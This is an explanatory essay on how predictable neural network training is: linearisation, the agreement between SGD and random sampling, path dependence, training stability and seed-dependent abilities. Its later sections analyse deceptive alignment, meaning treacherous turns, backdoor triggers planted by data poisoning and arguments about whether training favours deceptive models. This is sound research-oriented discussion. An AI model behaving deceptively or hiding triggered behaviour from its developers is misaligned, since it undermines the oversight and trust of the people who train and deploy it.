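The evidence best supports predictions of average test performance. With a suitable prompt and 64 examples per class, the pretrained model's kernel performed within 1.5 points of fine-tuning on several tasks, using only information available before fine-tuning. The condition number supports a weaker claim about which tasks will be harder.

Evidence that the exact function can be predicted is much weaker. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues compared outputs directly and found a gap at every penalty strength.

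The linearised theory predicts less variation between seeds for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, because all runs start from the same pretrained model rather than from different random functions. If SGD fits the data exactly, the order of the examples should not matter either, so every run should learn the same function, apart from the effect of randomly initialised additions such as a new output layer or LoRA's matrices. None of these studies tested this prediction, but it can be tested by repeating fine-tuning with different seeds.

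Behaviour on unusual inputs remains largely untested. The ImageNet control in the task arithmetic experiments used images from outside the fine-tuning tasks, but it measured only average accuracy on a standard benchmark.

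## How predictable training is when linearisation fails

Training can leave the tangent space and still have a predictable result. For example, gradient descent with small steps can train the toy network f(x) = θx + θ²x² to output 12 at x = 1. θ ends at 3 whether it starts at 0, 1 or 2, so the trained network outputs 6 at x = −1 in all three cases. The linearisations around those starting points predict −12, 3.33 and 5.6 at that input.

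The same network can also be unpredictable. The value θ = −4 fits the training example too, and training from any start below −0.5 reaches it. The network then outputs 20 at x = −1. Two runs that start at −0.49 and −0.51 therefore learn very different functions.

So evidence against premise 3 leaves open how predictable realistic networks are. That depends on how often different starting points and data orders lead to the same function, and on whether anyone can work out the result without training the network.

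### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked how often training finds each function that fits the data. They compared two probabilities for a function f and a training set S:

- P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that a network with random initial weights, trained by SGD until it classifies all of S correctly, ends at f.
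- P_B(f|S) is the probability that a network with random weights and no training computes f, given that it happens to classify all of S correctly.

The B stands for Bayesian, because the second calculation treats random networks as the prior distribution and the training set as evidence. If the two probabilities agree, the architecture and the distribution of random weights determine how often training produces each function, and gradient descent is just a fast way to find one.

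In the toy network, if θ starts as a standard normal random number, gradient descent ends at 3 whenever the start is above −0.5, which happens 69% of the time. If we instead draw θ from the same distribution without training and keep only the draws for which the output at x = 1 is almost exactly 12, about 97% of them lie near 3. This is because a standard normal number is 33 times as likely to fall near 3 as near −4. Both methods usually give the same function, but random sampling does so more often.

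For real networks, Mingard and colleagues defined each function by the labels it gives to a small test set, usually 100 inputs in two classes. This still allows about 1.3 × 10³⁰ functions. They estimated P_SGD by training between 10,000 and a million networks and counting how often each function appeared. Random weights would almost never fit thousands of training examples, so they estimated P_B with the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide random networks.

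Mingard and colleagues' main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both P_SGD and P_B, and each function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions found in both samples made up 97.7% of P_SGD and 99.96% of P_B. The two probabilities also correlated well when they used other optimisers, including Adam, and when they trained convolutional networks on pictures of clothes and a recurrent network on film reviews.

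They attribute the agreement to the range of P_B, which varies over hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the data. Gradient descent would need a very strong bias of its own to change which functions it finds most often. Consistent with this, the agreement weakened when they randomised 20% of the training labels, which makes P_B less uneven. The functions found by both methods then made up 99.3% of P_B but only 24.3% of P_SGD, and the trained networks had an average test error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

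The agreement is less surprising than it might seem given the number of possible functions. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly the product of one factor per image. Two methods that agree about which of the 100 images are hard will therefore assign similar probabilities to most functions. The test images also resembled the training images, so the experiment did not examine behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

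### Why random sampling is a different claim

Wentworth's view that SGD picks at random among the tickets combined this random-sampling result with the tangent space hypothesis, but either could be true without the other. Random sampling draws from all possible parameters and does not require the trained network to be near its starting point. It also predicts only how often each function appears over many seeds, whereas the tangent space hypothesis predicts which function a particular seed leads to.

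Mingard and colleagues compared the two claims by also sampling functions from the infinite-width limit of linearised training. SGD found every function in that sample, but those functions made up only 65.8% of P_SGD. In this experiment, random sampling therefore described the results of SGD better than linearised training did, although the average test errors of all three methods were within 0.3 percentage points. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the infinitely small learning rate in the linearised theory caused the difference.

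They also found that P_B strongly favours simple functions. Even if complex functions have almost no probability, some simple functions may also have very little, so this bias does not guarantee that training will find whichever simple rule fits the data. Parity, for instance, is easy to state but very hard for kernel regression to learn.

Whether training favours simple functions depends on what "simple" means. Mingard and colleagues measured a function's complexity by the fraction of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. By this measure, parity is as complex as a function can be, because changing any one bit changes the answer. To study functions with many errors, they flipped randomly chosen test labels, which produces irregular functions rather than simple rules that happen to be wrong. Simon and colleagues consider it an open question whether deep learning minimises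 some measure of complexity and, if so, which one. Candidates include the length of the shortest program, the size of a circuit and the size of the weights.

### High and low path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which the learned function depends on the course of training, rather than only on the data, architecture and objective. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described two extremes in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), while discussing whether training would produce deceptive AI systems. When path dependence is high, different training runs can converge to very different models, whereas when it is low, similar training processes converge to essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens early in training.

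Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence included fine-tuned language models that did equally well on their training task but behaved differently elsewhere. He also cited reinforcement learning, where one run can succeed and another with the same setup fail, and a paper arguing that researchers could often obtain statistically significant results by choosing among runs. His evidence for low path dependence included grokking, because the network always ends at the exact algorithm, and the work of Mingard and colleagues. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but thought both were realistic possibilities, with a continuum between them.

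Grokking shows that training can replace a network's first solution with a different one. In the earlier six-weight example, weight decay brought runs with very different initial weights close to the same final function. But this happens only if training lasts long enough and something such as weight decay keeps changing the network after it has fitted the data.

The agreement between P_SGD and P_B is weaker evidence of predictability than Hubinger suggests. Suppose two functions fit the data and each has a 50% probability under both random sampling and SGD. The agreement is then perfect, yet two runs learn different functions half the time. Mingard and colleagues tested whether gradient descent changes the probability of each function relative to random sampling. Whether separate runs learn the same function depends on how much of the probability falls on a single function.

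### Fine-tuned models that agree and then disagree

Hubinger's example of fine-tuned models came from McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on MNLI, the sentence-implication task. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the random initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples differed.

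On new MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 models got 6,526 right and 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This gives the wrong answer for pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Such pairs form one of the six main categories of HANS, and accuracy on them ranged from 0% to 66% across the models. The models were reasonably consistent on the other five categories.

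The models that used the shortcut also ended up in a different part of parameter space from those that did not. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study in which Juneja and co-workers grouped the 100 models by whether the loss stays low along a path between their weights. The two groups were essentially the same as those found by sorting the models by their accuracy on the difficult HANS examples.

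Under linearisation, fine-tuning runs should differ little. The BERT experiment is not a clean test of this prediction because every run had a new random output layer. Malladi and co-workers also found that fine-tuning did not behave linearly on some tasks, including MNLI, even with a prompt in place of the new layer.

Average accuracy can also vary between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, mostly because the test set was small. The paper estimates that the standard deviation would be only 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar examples. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation came from real differences in quality between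 runs.

### When the outcome becomes stable

Frankle and colleagues measured when the order of the data stops affecting where training ends. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error rose by less than two percentage points, they called the network stable from step k. A larger rise, known as a barrier, means the copies have reached separate minima.

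The toy network has a barrier between its two solutions, θ = 3 and θ = −4. Halfway between them, it outputs −0.25 at x = 1 instead of 12.

Of the networks they tested, only a small one for handwritten digits was stable from the start. For the others, the error between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. They became stable later, as measured on test images:

| Network | Data | Stable after |
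|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

The large barriers at the start are further evidence against premise 3. If a network is linear in its parameters, the usual losses are convex, so the loss between two solutions can't rise above a straight line between their losses. A large barrier therefore means the linearisation fails somewhere in the region containing both solutions. The timing also helps explain the revised lottery ticket hypothesis, since Frankle and colleagues found that sparse subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable to changes in the order of the data.

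Even when training is stable in this sense, with no barrier between the two copies, they can compute different functions and make different predictions for individual images.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two identical copies of a ResNet-20, changed one slightly, and trained both without randomness, using the same examples in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier between them at the end. The same small changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. In the second half of training, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, still led to a barrier.

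Kwok and colleagues considered whether the two networks might differ only in the order of their hidden units, but reordering the units to match did not lower the barriers. The networks' internal representations also differed more when the change was larger or came earlier. A shallower, wider network was more stable, and they suggest this is because it is closer to the linearised regime. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training also helped, but even combining this with the shallower, wider network did not remove the barriers.

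This makes it hard to predict the exact weights by any approximate calculation. A small error in the calculation early in training has the same effect as changing a weight, and can lead to a different minimum. This sensitivity matters less for predicting average performance, because the two networks reached similar accuracy.

Pretrained models were generally much less sensitive than randomly initialised ones. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable, and so more predictable, for image classifiers, but not always for language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a version of BERT from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and on two of the five tasks the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. They saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent language model, on mathematics problems.

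### Agreement across widths

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that networks can learn features and still be predictable. The researchers trained networks of different widths on the same data, using μP, the parametrisation that keeps feature learning at any width. If the networks approach a common limit as width increases, researchers can use a narrower network to predict what a wider one will do.

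On CIFAR-5m, residual networks of width 128 or more had nearly the same loss throughout a pass over five million images. Their outputs on individual test images and the distributions of activity in their hidden layers also agreed. On ImageNet, close agreement over four passes through the data required a width of about 512. Transformers trained on Wikipedia text required a width of about 4,000, and their attention matrices, which record how much each position in a text draws on every other, also became nearly identical. Networks of these widths are common in practice.

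This agreement does not depend on lazy training. On CIFAR-5m, the distribution of hidden activities started as Gaussian and changed during training, but the final distribution was nearly the same at every large width.

On the harder tasks, the agreement broke down as training went on. Networks of different widths had the same loss early on, but the narrower ones later fell behind, so the width needed to match the limit increased with training time. Vyas and colleagues attributed this to random variation between seeds and a systematic disadvantage of narrow networks. The variation shrinks in inverse proportion to width, and averaging many networks removes it. Averaging doesn't remove the systematic disadvantage, so a single wide network did better than an average of many narrow ones. This disadvantage was the larger effect on ImageNet and text.

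Repeating the data also weakened the agreement. When networks trained for many passes over 200,000 images, their error on the training images did not settle to a common value even at the largest feasible widths, although their error on test images did.

These results and the sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues found can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because networks with very different weights can give nearly the same outputs on ordinary images. Width may matter too, because a standard ResNet-20 has at most 64 channels in a layer, fewer than the 128 at which agreement began on CIFAR-5m.

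Vyas and colleagues had no formula for the infinite limit, so they used their widest network in its place. They therefore make predictions by training one network and comparing it with another. This saves computation if the first network is smaller, but it still requires training.

### What a theory of training could predict

Simon and colleagues (2026) argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they propose calling it "learning mechanics". They want the theory to make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, mainly about averages over many weights and examples. They compare it to physics, where physicists can use the gas laws to predict pressure without tracking each molecule.

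Their clearest example is the scaling law. Within a family of models, the test loss falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data or the number of parameters, so developers can predict a large model's loss by extrapolating from small ones. They have to measure the small models' losses to do this, because no theory can yet reliably predict the exponent of the power law from the data and the architecture.

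Other predictions concern training settings, such as learning rates that carry over between network widths under μP. Researchers have also made progress in describing the path the weights take. The average path of gradient descent that uses the whole training set at each step closely follows gradient flow with an added penalty on the curvature of the loss. This describes realistic networks well outside the lazy regime, but using it to predict a particular network still requires simulating the flow.

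Some regularities go beyond averages. Simon and colleagues describe evidence that two diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, produce almost identical images from the same noise even when their architectures differ. In that case, the data seem to determine the learned function almost completely. Simon and colleagues also discuss evidence that networks trained from different seeds learn similar internal representations, but they note that the apparent similarity depends on how one measures it and list the question as open.

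Proponents of learning mechanics acknowledge its limits. They divide the study of deep learning into physics, biology and psychology, and place a model's capabilities, personality and goals under psychology, the level furthest from learning mechanics. A successful theory could therefore predict a model's loss accurately without predicting how the model will behave in an unusual situation.

### Abilities that depend on the seed

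Experiments on language models show how a smooth average can hide large differences between runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one for models that handled the longer numbers well and one for those that did badly. With some seeds, performance improved steadily with size, while with others it jumped because one model fell in the low cluster and the next size up fell in the high one.

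An average is a poor prediction when results fall into separate clusters. If 60% of seeds score 95% and the rest score 5%, the mean is 59%, which is far from any single model's score. The probability of success would be a more useful prediction.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends this to models trained on ordinary text, using the repeated runs from *PolyPythias*. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns they require. The paper also cites evidence that, on many tasks, models of a given size either succeed reliably or fail entirely depending on the seed, and that larger models succeed more often. A particular ability may therefore become more predictable as models grow, once they acquire it with nearly every seed. The models studied are small, so these results provide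 little direct evidence about tasks at which current models only sometimes succeed.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that, even in ordinary next-word prediction, models from different seeds came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words, and on function words such as "the" and "of", than on rare words and content words. Frequent words count for more in the average loss, so two models can have similar losses and still disagree considerably about rare words.

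## Whether deceptive behaviour would already be present at initialisation

AI safety researchers worry most about a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well throughout training and then changes its behaviour when it gets a chance to do harm. Abram Demski argued in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that such behaviour is already present in the network before training starts.

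### Demski's argument

Let T be the training that developers actually carry out. The argument then has four steps:

1. Someone clever enough could design another training regime, T′, that gives nearly or exactly the same behaviour on T but harmful behaviour on some other inputs.
2. On the lottery ticket view, training picks out a ticket that the random network already contains. The ticket that makes T′ work is therefore already there when developers train on T.
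3. This ticket performs well on T, so training on T has no reason to reject it.
4. There may therefore be a good chance that training on T produces a network that behaves as if T′ had trained it.

The first step is the best supported. A reader pointed Demski to backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data so that the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

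Demski first meant the argument to refute one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis by deriving an absurd conclusion from it. The mere existence of T′ did not seem to him a good enough reason to expect a treacherous turn from training on T. By the time he published the argument, he was no longer sure the conclusion was absurd.

If the conclusion is true, it undermines a common type of safety argument that works like a proof by induction. The base case is that a randomly initialised network is not deceptive. The inductive step is that a suitable training method keeps a non-deceptive network non-deceptive, often because the network stays in a "basin of corrigibility", a region where it accepts correction. Demski thought most such proposals focused on the inductive step and assumed the base case. If the initial network already contains deceptive tickets, a method that works only in their absence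 does not apply even at the start of training.

One commenter replied that a little deception might not matter, because lying helps only those who are fairly good at it. Small updates could therefore reduce the loss without making a barely deceptive network more deceptive. Demski agreed that this depends on the training method, but said that anyone who relies on a basin has to address it.

### Two objections from Kokotajlo

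Daniel Kokotajlo, whose paraphrase of the lottery ticket hypothesis Wentworth had set out to update, raised two objections. The first was that benign tickets might outnumber the harmful one, in which case the network's overall behaviour would be benign even if the harmful ticket scored as well as the others on T. Demski accepted that this might establish the base case, if the mathematics works out for the particular safety argument.

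Kokotajlo's second objection was that T′ might create the harmful behaviour rather than find it. He compared this to brainwashing someone to become violent on hearing a codeword and to act normally otherwise. Before the brainwashing, the "ticket" that makes this possible is already present, but the ticket is just the person, and the codeword has no effect on them.

Demski replied that this fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would remove the concern, but seems less consistent with the tangent space hypothesis. Under the original hypothesis, T and T′ could train the same subnetwork differently, but the tickets in the tangent space are already finished functions.

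### A trigger in the linearised network

We can check the argument in a small case with the formula for the linearised solution. T consists of the two training inputs from the earlier examples, with labels 1 and 0. Their kernel matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the initial function is zero. The trigger is a third input, whose kernel value is 0.1 with each training input and 2 with itself. T′ adds the trigger to T with the label −5, which stands for harmful behaviour.

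After training on T, each training label carries over to the trigger with a weight of 0.1 × (2/3 − 1/3) ≈ 0.03, so the output on the trigger is about 0.03. Training on T′ fits all three examples, so the output on the trigger is −5.

A linearisation with four parameters is enough to see why. The kernel values above result if the gradients are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) on the training inputs and (0.1, 0, 0, 1.41) on the trigger. The two solutions are then:

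| Training | Parameter change | Length | Training outputs | Trigger output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | (0.33, 0.67, −0.33, 0) | 0.82 | 1 and 0 | 0.03 |
| T′ | (0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −3.56) | 3.66 | 1 and 0 | −5 |

Both functions lie in the parameter tangent space and fit T perfectly, so the first two steps of Demski's argument hold. But training on T reaches only the first function. The harmful function requires the fourth parameter to be −3.56, and training on T never changes that parameter because neither training gradient has a component along it. This follows from the formula rather than from an experiment.

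The tangent space also contains functions that fit T and output 0, 5 or a million on the trigger, so containing the harmful function is a very weak property. A commenter in a related discussion made the same point by arguing that a rock also "contains" deceptive agents if one can view it as a mixture of computations.

The third step, that training on T does not remove the ticket, is true if the network already computes the harmful function when that training begins. Its errors on T are then zero, so the gradient is zero and the trigger output stays at −5. But the fourth step requires training on T to lead a network towards the harmful function, and it does not.

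Kokotajlo's second objection therefore holds in a modified form. The harmful function was in the tangent space from the start, but only T′ contains the label that selects it.

### Changing the assumptions

The result depends on the initial function, on how closely the trigger is related to the training data, and on the kernel staying fixed.

With a random initial function, the trigger output after training on T varies between seeds. If the covariance of the initial outputs is half the kernel, as in the earlier example, the trigger output has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1.0, so it is −5 or lower for about one seed in four million. Among many millions of unrelated inputs, a few would have outputs this extreme, but they would be arbitrary inputs with no connection to opportunities for harm.

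The starting function can matter much more when it comes from earlier training. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) reports that networks trained first on random labels and then on the true ones fitted the true labels perfectly but generalised poorly. Regularisation and momentum removed the effect. Fine-tuning also starts from a trained function, so harmful behaviour learned in pretraining could survive if the fine-tuning data doesn't cover it.

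Forcing a trigger's output to −5 can take a much larger parameter change if the trigger closely resembles a training input. Suppose its kernel values with the two training inputs are 1.9 and 1, so it is almost a copy of the first. Training on T then gives it an output of 0.93, close to the first input's label. Forcing the output to −5 would take a parameter change of length 13.5, compared with 3.66 for the unrelated trigger. Many real backdoors use triggers like this, made by adding something small to an ordinary input.

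Being related to the training data is not always protective, though. With an identity activation function, the output scales with the input, so training on T alone, without T′, gives an output of −5 when the input is −5 times the first training input.

Feature learning weakens both Demski's argument and the reply to it. If the kernel changes during training, the trained function may lie outside the initial tangent space, so the network need not have contained that function at the start. But a trigger that was initially unrelated to the training data may also become closely related to it, and the calculation with the initial kernel no longer applies. If the kernel changes, even a proof that the initial tangent space contained nothing harmful would not guarantee that the trained network is harmless.

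### Bad solutions near the path of SGD

Experiments on ordinary networks also show that a harmful solution can be available without training selecting it. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on extra examples, and found parameters that fit the training data but generalise badly. These solutions lay close to every point examined on the path of SGD, yet ordinary SGD avoided them. In one two-class problem, the bad solutions scored below 53% on test data, while SGD reached 98.5%.

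*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) offers a possible reason, which also supports Kokotajlo's first objection. It added mislabelled examples to subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the volume of the low-loss region around each solution. Solutions that also fitted the mislabelled examples typically had much less volume than those found by normal training, so training would be less likely to find them. Even about 3% of extra mislabelled data made a noticeable difference, although there were exceptions on CIFAR-10 when the amount was small.

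Neither experiment closely resembles a treacherous turn, because the bad solutions were wrong on inputs like the training data, where the correct examples give plenty of guidance. A backdoor that changes the output only on rare inputs might occupy almost as much volume in parameter space as a benign solution.

### Hubinger's case for deception

In Evan Hubinger's account, deception develops during training, so his argument does not depend on what a random network contains. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* he compared three types of model that behave equally well in training. The first has exactly the goals its developers want. The second aims to find out what they want and do it. The third, the deceptively aligned model, has some other long-term goal and behaves well so that training will leave that goal intact.

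Under high path dependence, he expected the model to first learn rough proxies for the intended goal, such as moving to the right in a game where the coin is always on the right. Meanwhile, the model learns about the world, including the fact that it is in training. Perfecting the proxies, or making the model aim for precisely what the developers want, takes many steps with diminishing returns. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal takes fewer steps. The model can then infer that it should do whatever training rewards, and its performance improves at once.

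Under low path dependence, Hubinger compared the models by simplicity and speed. All three need to understand the world and to plan, so he thought they differed in complexity mainly because of their goals. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal, whereas the goals of the other two must specify something about what the developers want. Deception is slower, because the model has to work out each time that behaving as the developers want serves its own goal. Hubinger doubted that this slowness would prevent deception, since he thought strongly favouring fast computation leads to poor generalisation.

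He concluded that gradient descent favours deception by default in both cases, but acknowledged that he had considered only one path to each type of model and only two of the biases that training might have. When asked for numbers, he put the chance of deceptive alignment eventually appearing at about 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and at about 70% if they keep scaling up language modelling. He warned against taking these figures too seriously. A later commenter noted that models have since become able to recognise evaluations, which supports the step in which a model learns about its own situation.

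### Whether simplicity favours deception

A commenter on Hubinger's talk replied that a deceptive model's goal may not be simpler than an aligned model's. To act aligned during training, a deceptive model must also represent what training rewards. An aligned model could use the same representation as its goal by adding a short pointer to it. The commenter also doubted that a proxy goal could easily be made long-term, since the model would already need to be able to plan over long periods.

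In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope argued against the related claim that deceptive models are likely because more goals are compatible with deception than with honesty. They pointed out that the same reasoning predicts networks never generalise. Almost all functions that fit 992 training problems in four-digit addition are wrong on most of the other 100 million or so problems, yet a network trained on those 992 did generalise.

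Hubinger and others replied that one should count programs or parameter settings instead of functions. Simple functions have more of these, so this count predicts that networks generalise. The same count might still favour deception, because a capable model with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to behave well in training.

The answer then depends on how one weights the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this problem with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one chooses the chord. The four-parameter example has the same problem. Suppose training picked at random among the parameter changes that fit T, weighted by a normal distribution centred on zero. If each parameter has a standard deviation of 1, the trigger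 output is −5 or lower in about one in 5,500 draws. With a standard deviation of 10, it is that low in 36% of draws.

"Simplicity" is no better defined, and Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), complains that discussions of it are often vague. Belrose and Pope argue that the biases researchers have observed count against deception, because networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a treacherous turn requires a drastic change in response to a subtle cue. The near-copy trigger illustrates this, since the harmful function needs a parameter change about 17 times as long as the solution for T does. But that calculation uses the initial kernel. A network that has learned to tell training from deployment may represent the two very differently even when the inputs look almost the same, and switching behaviour between them would then need a much smaller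 parameter change.
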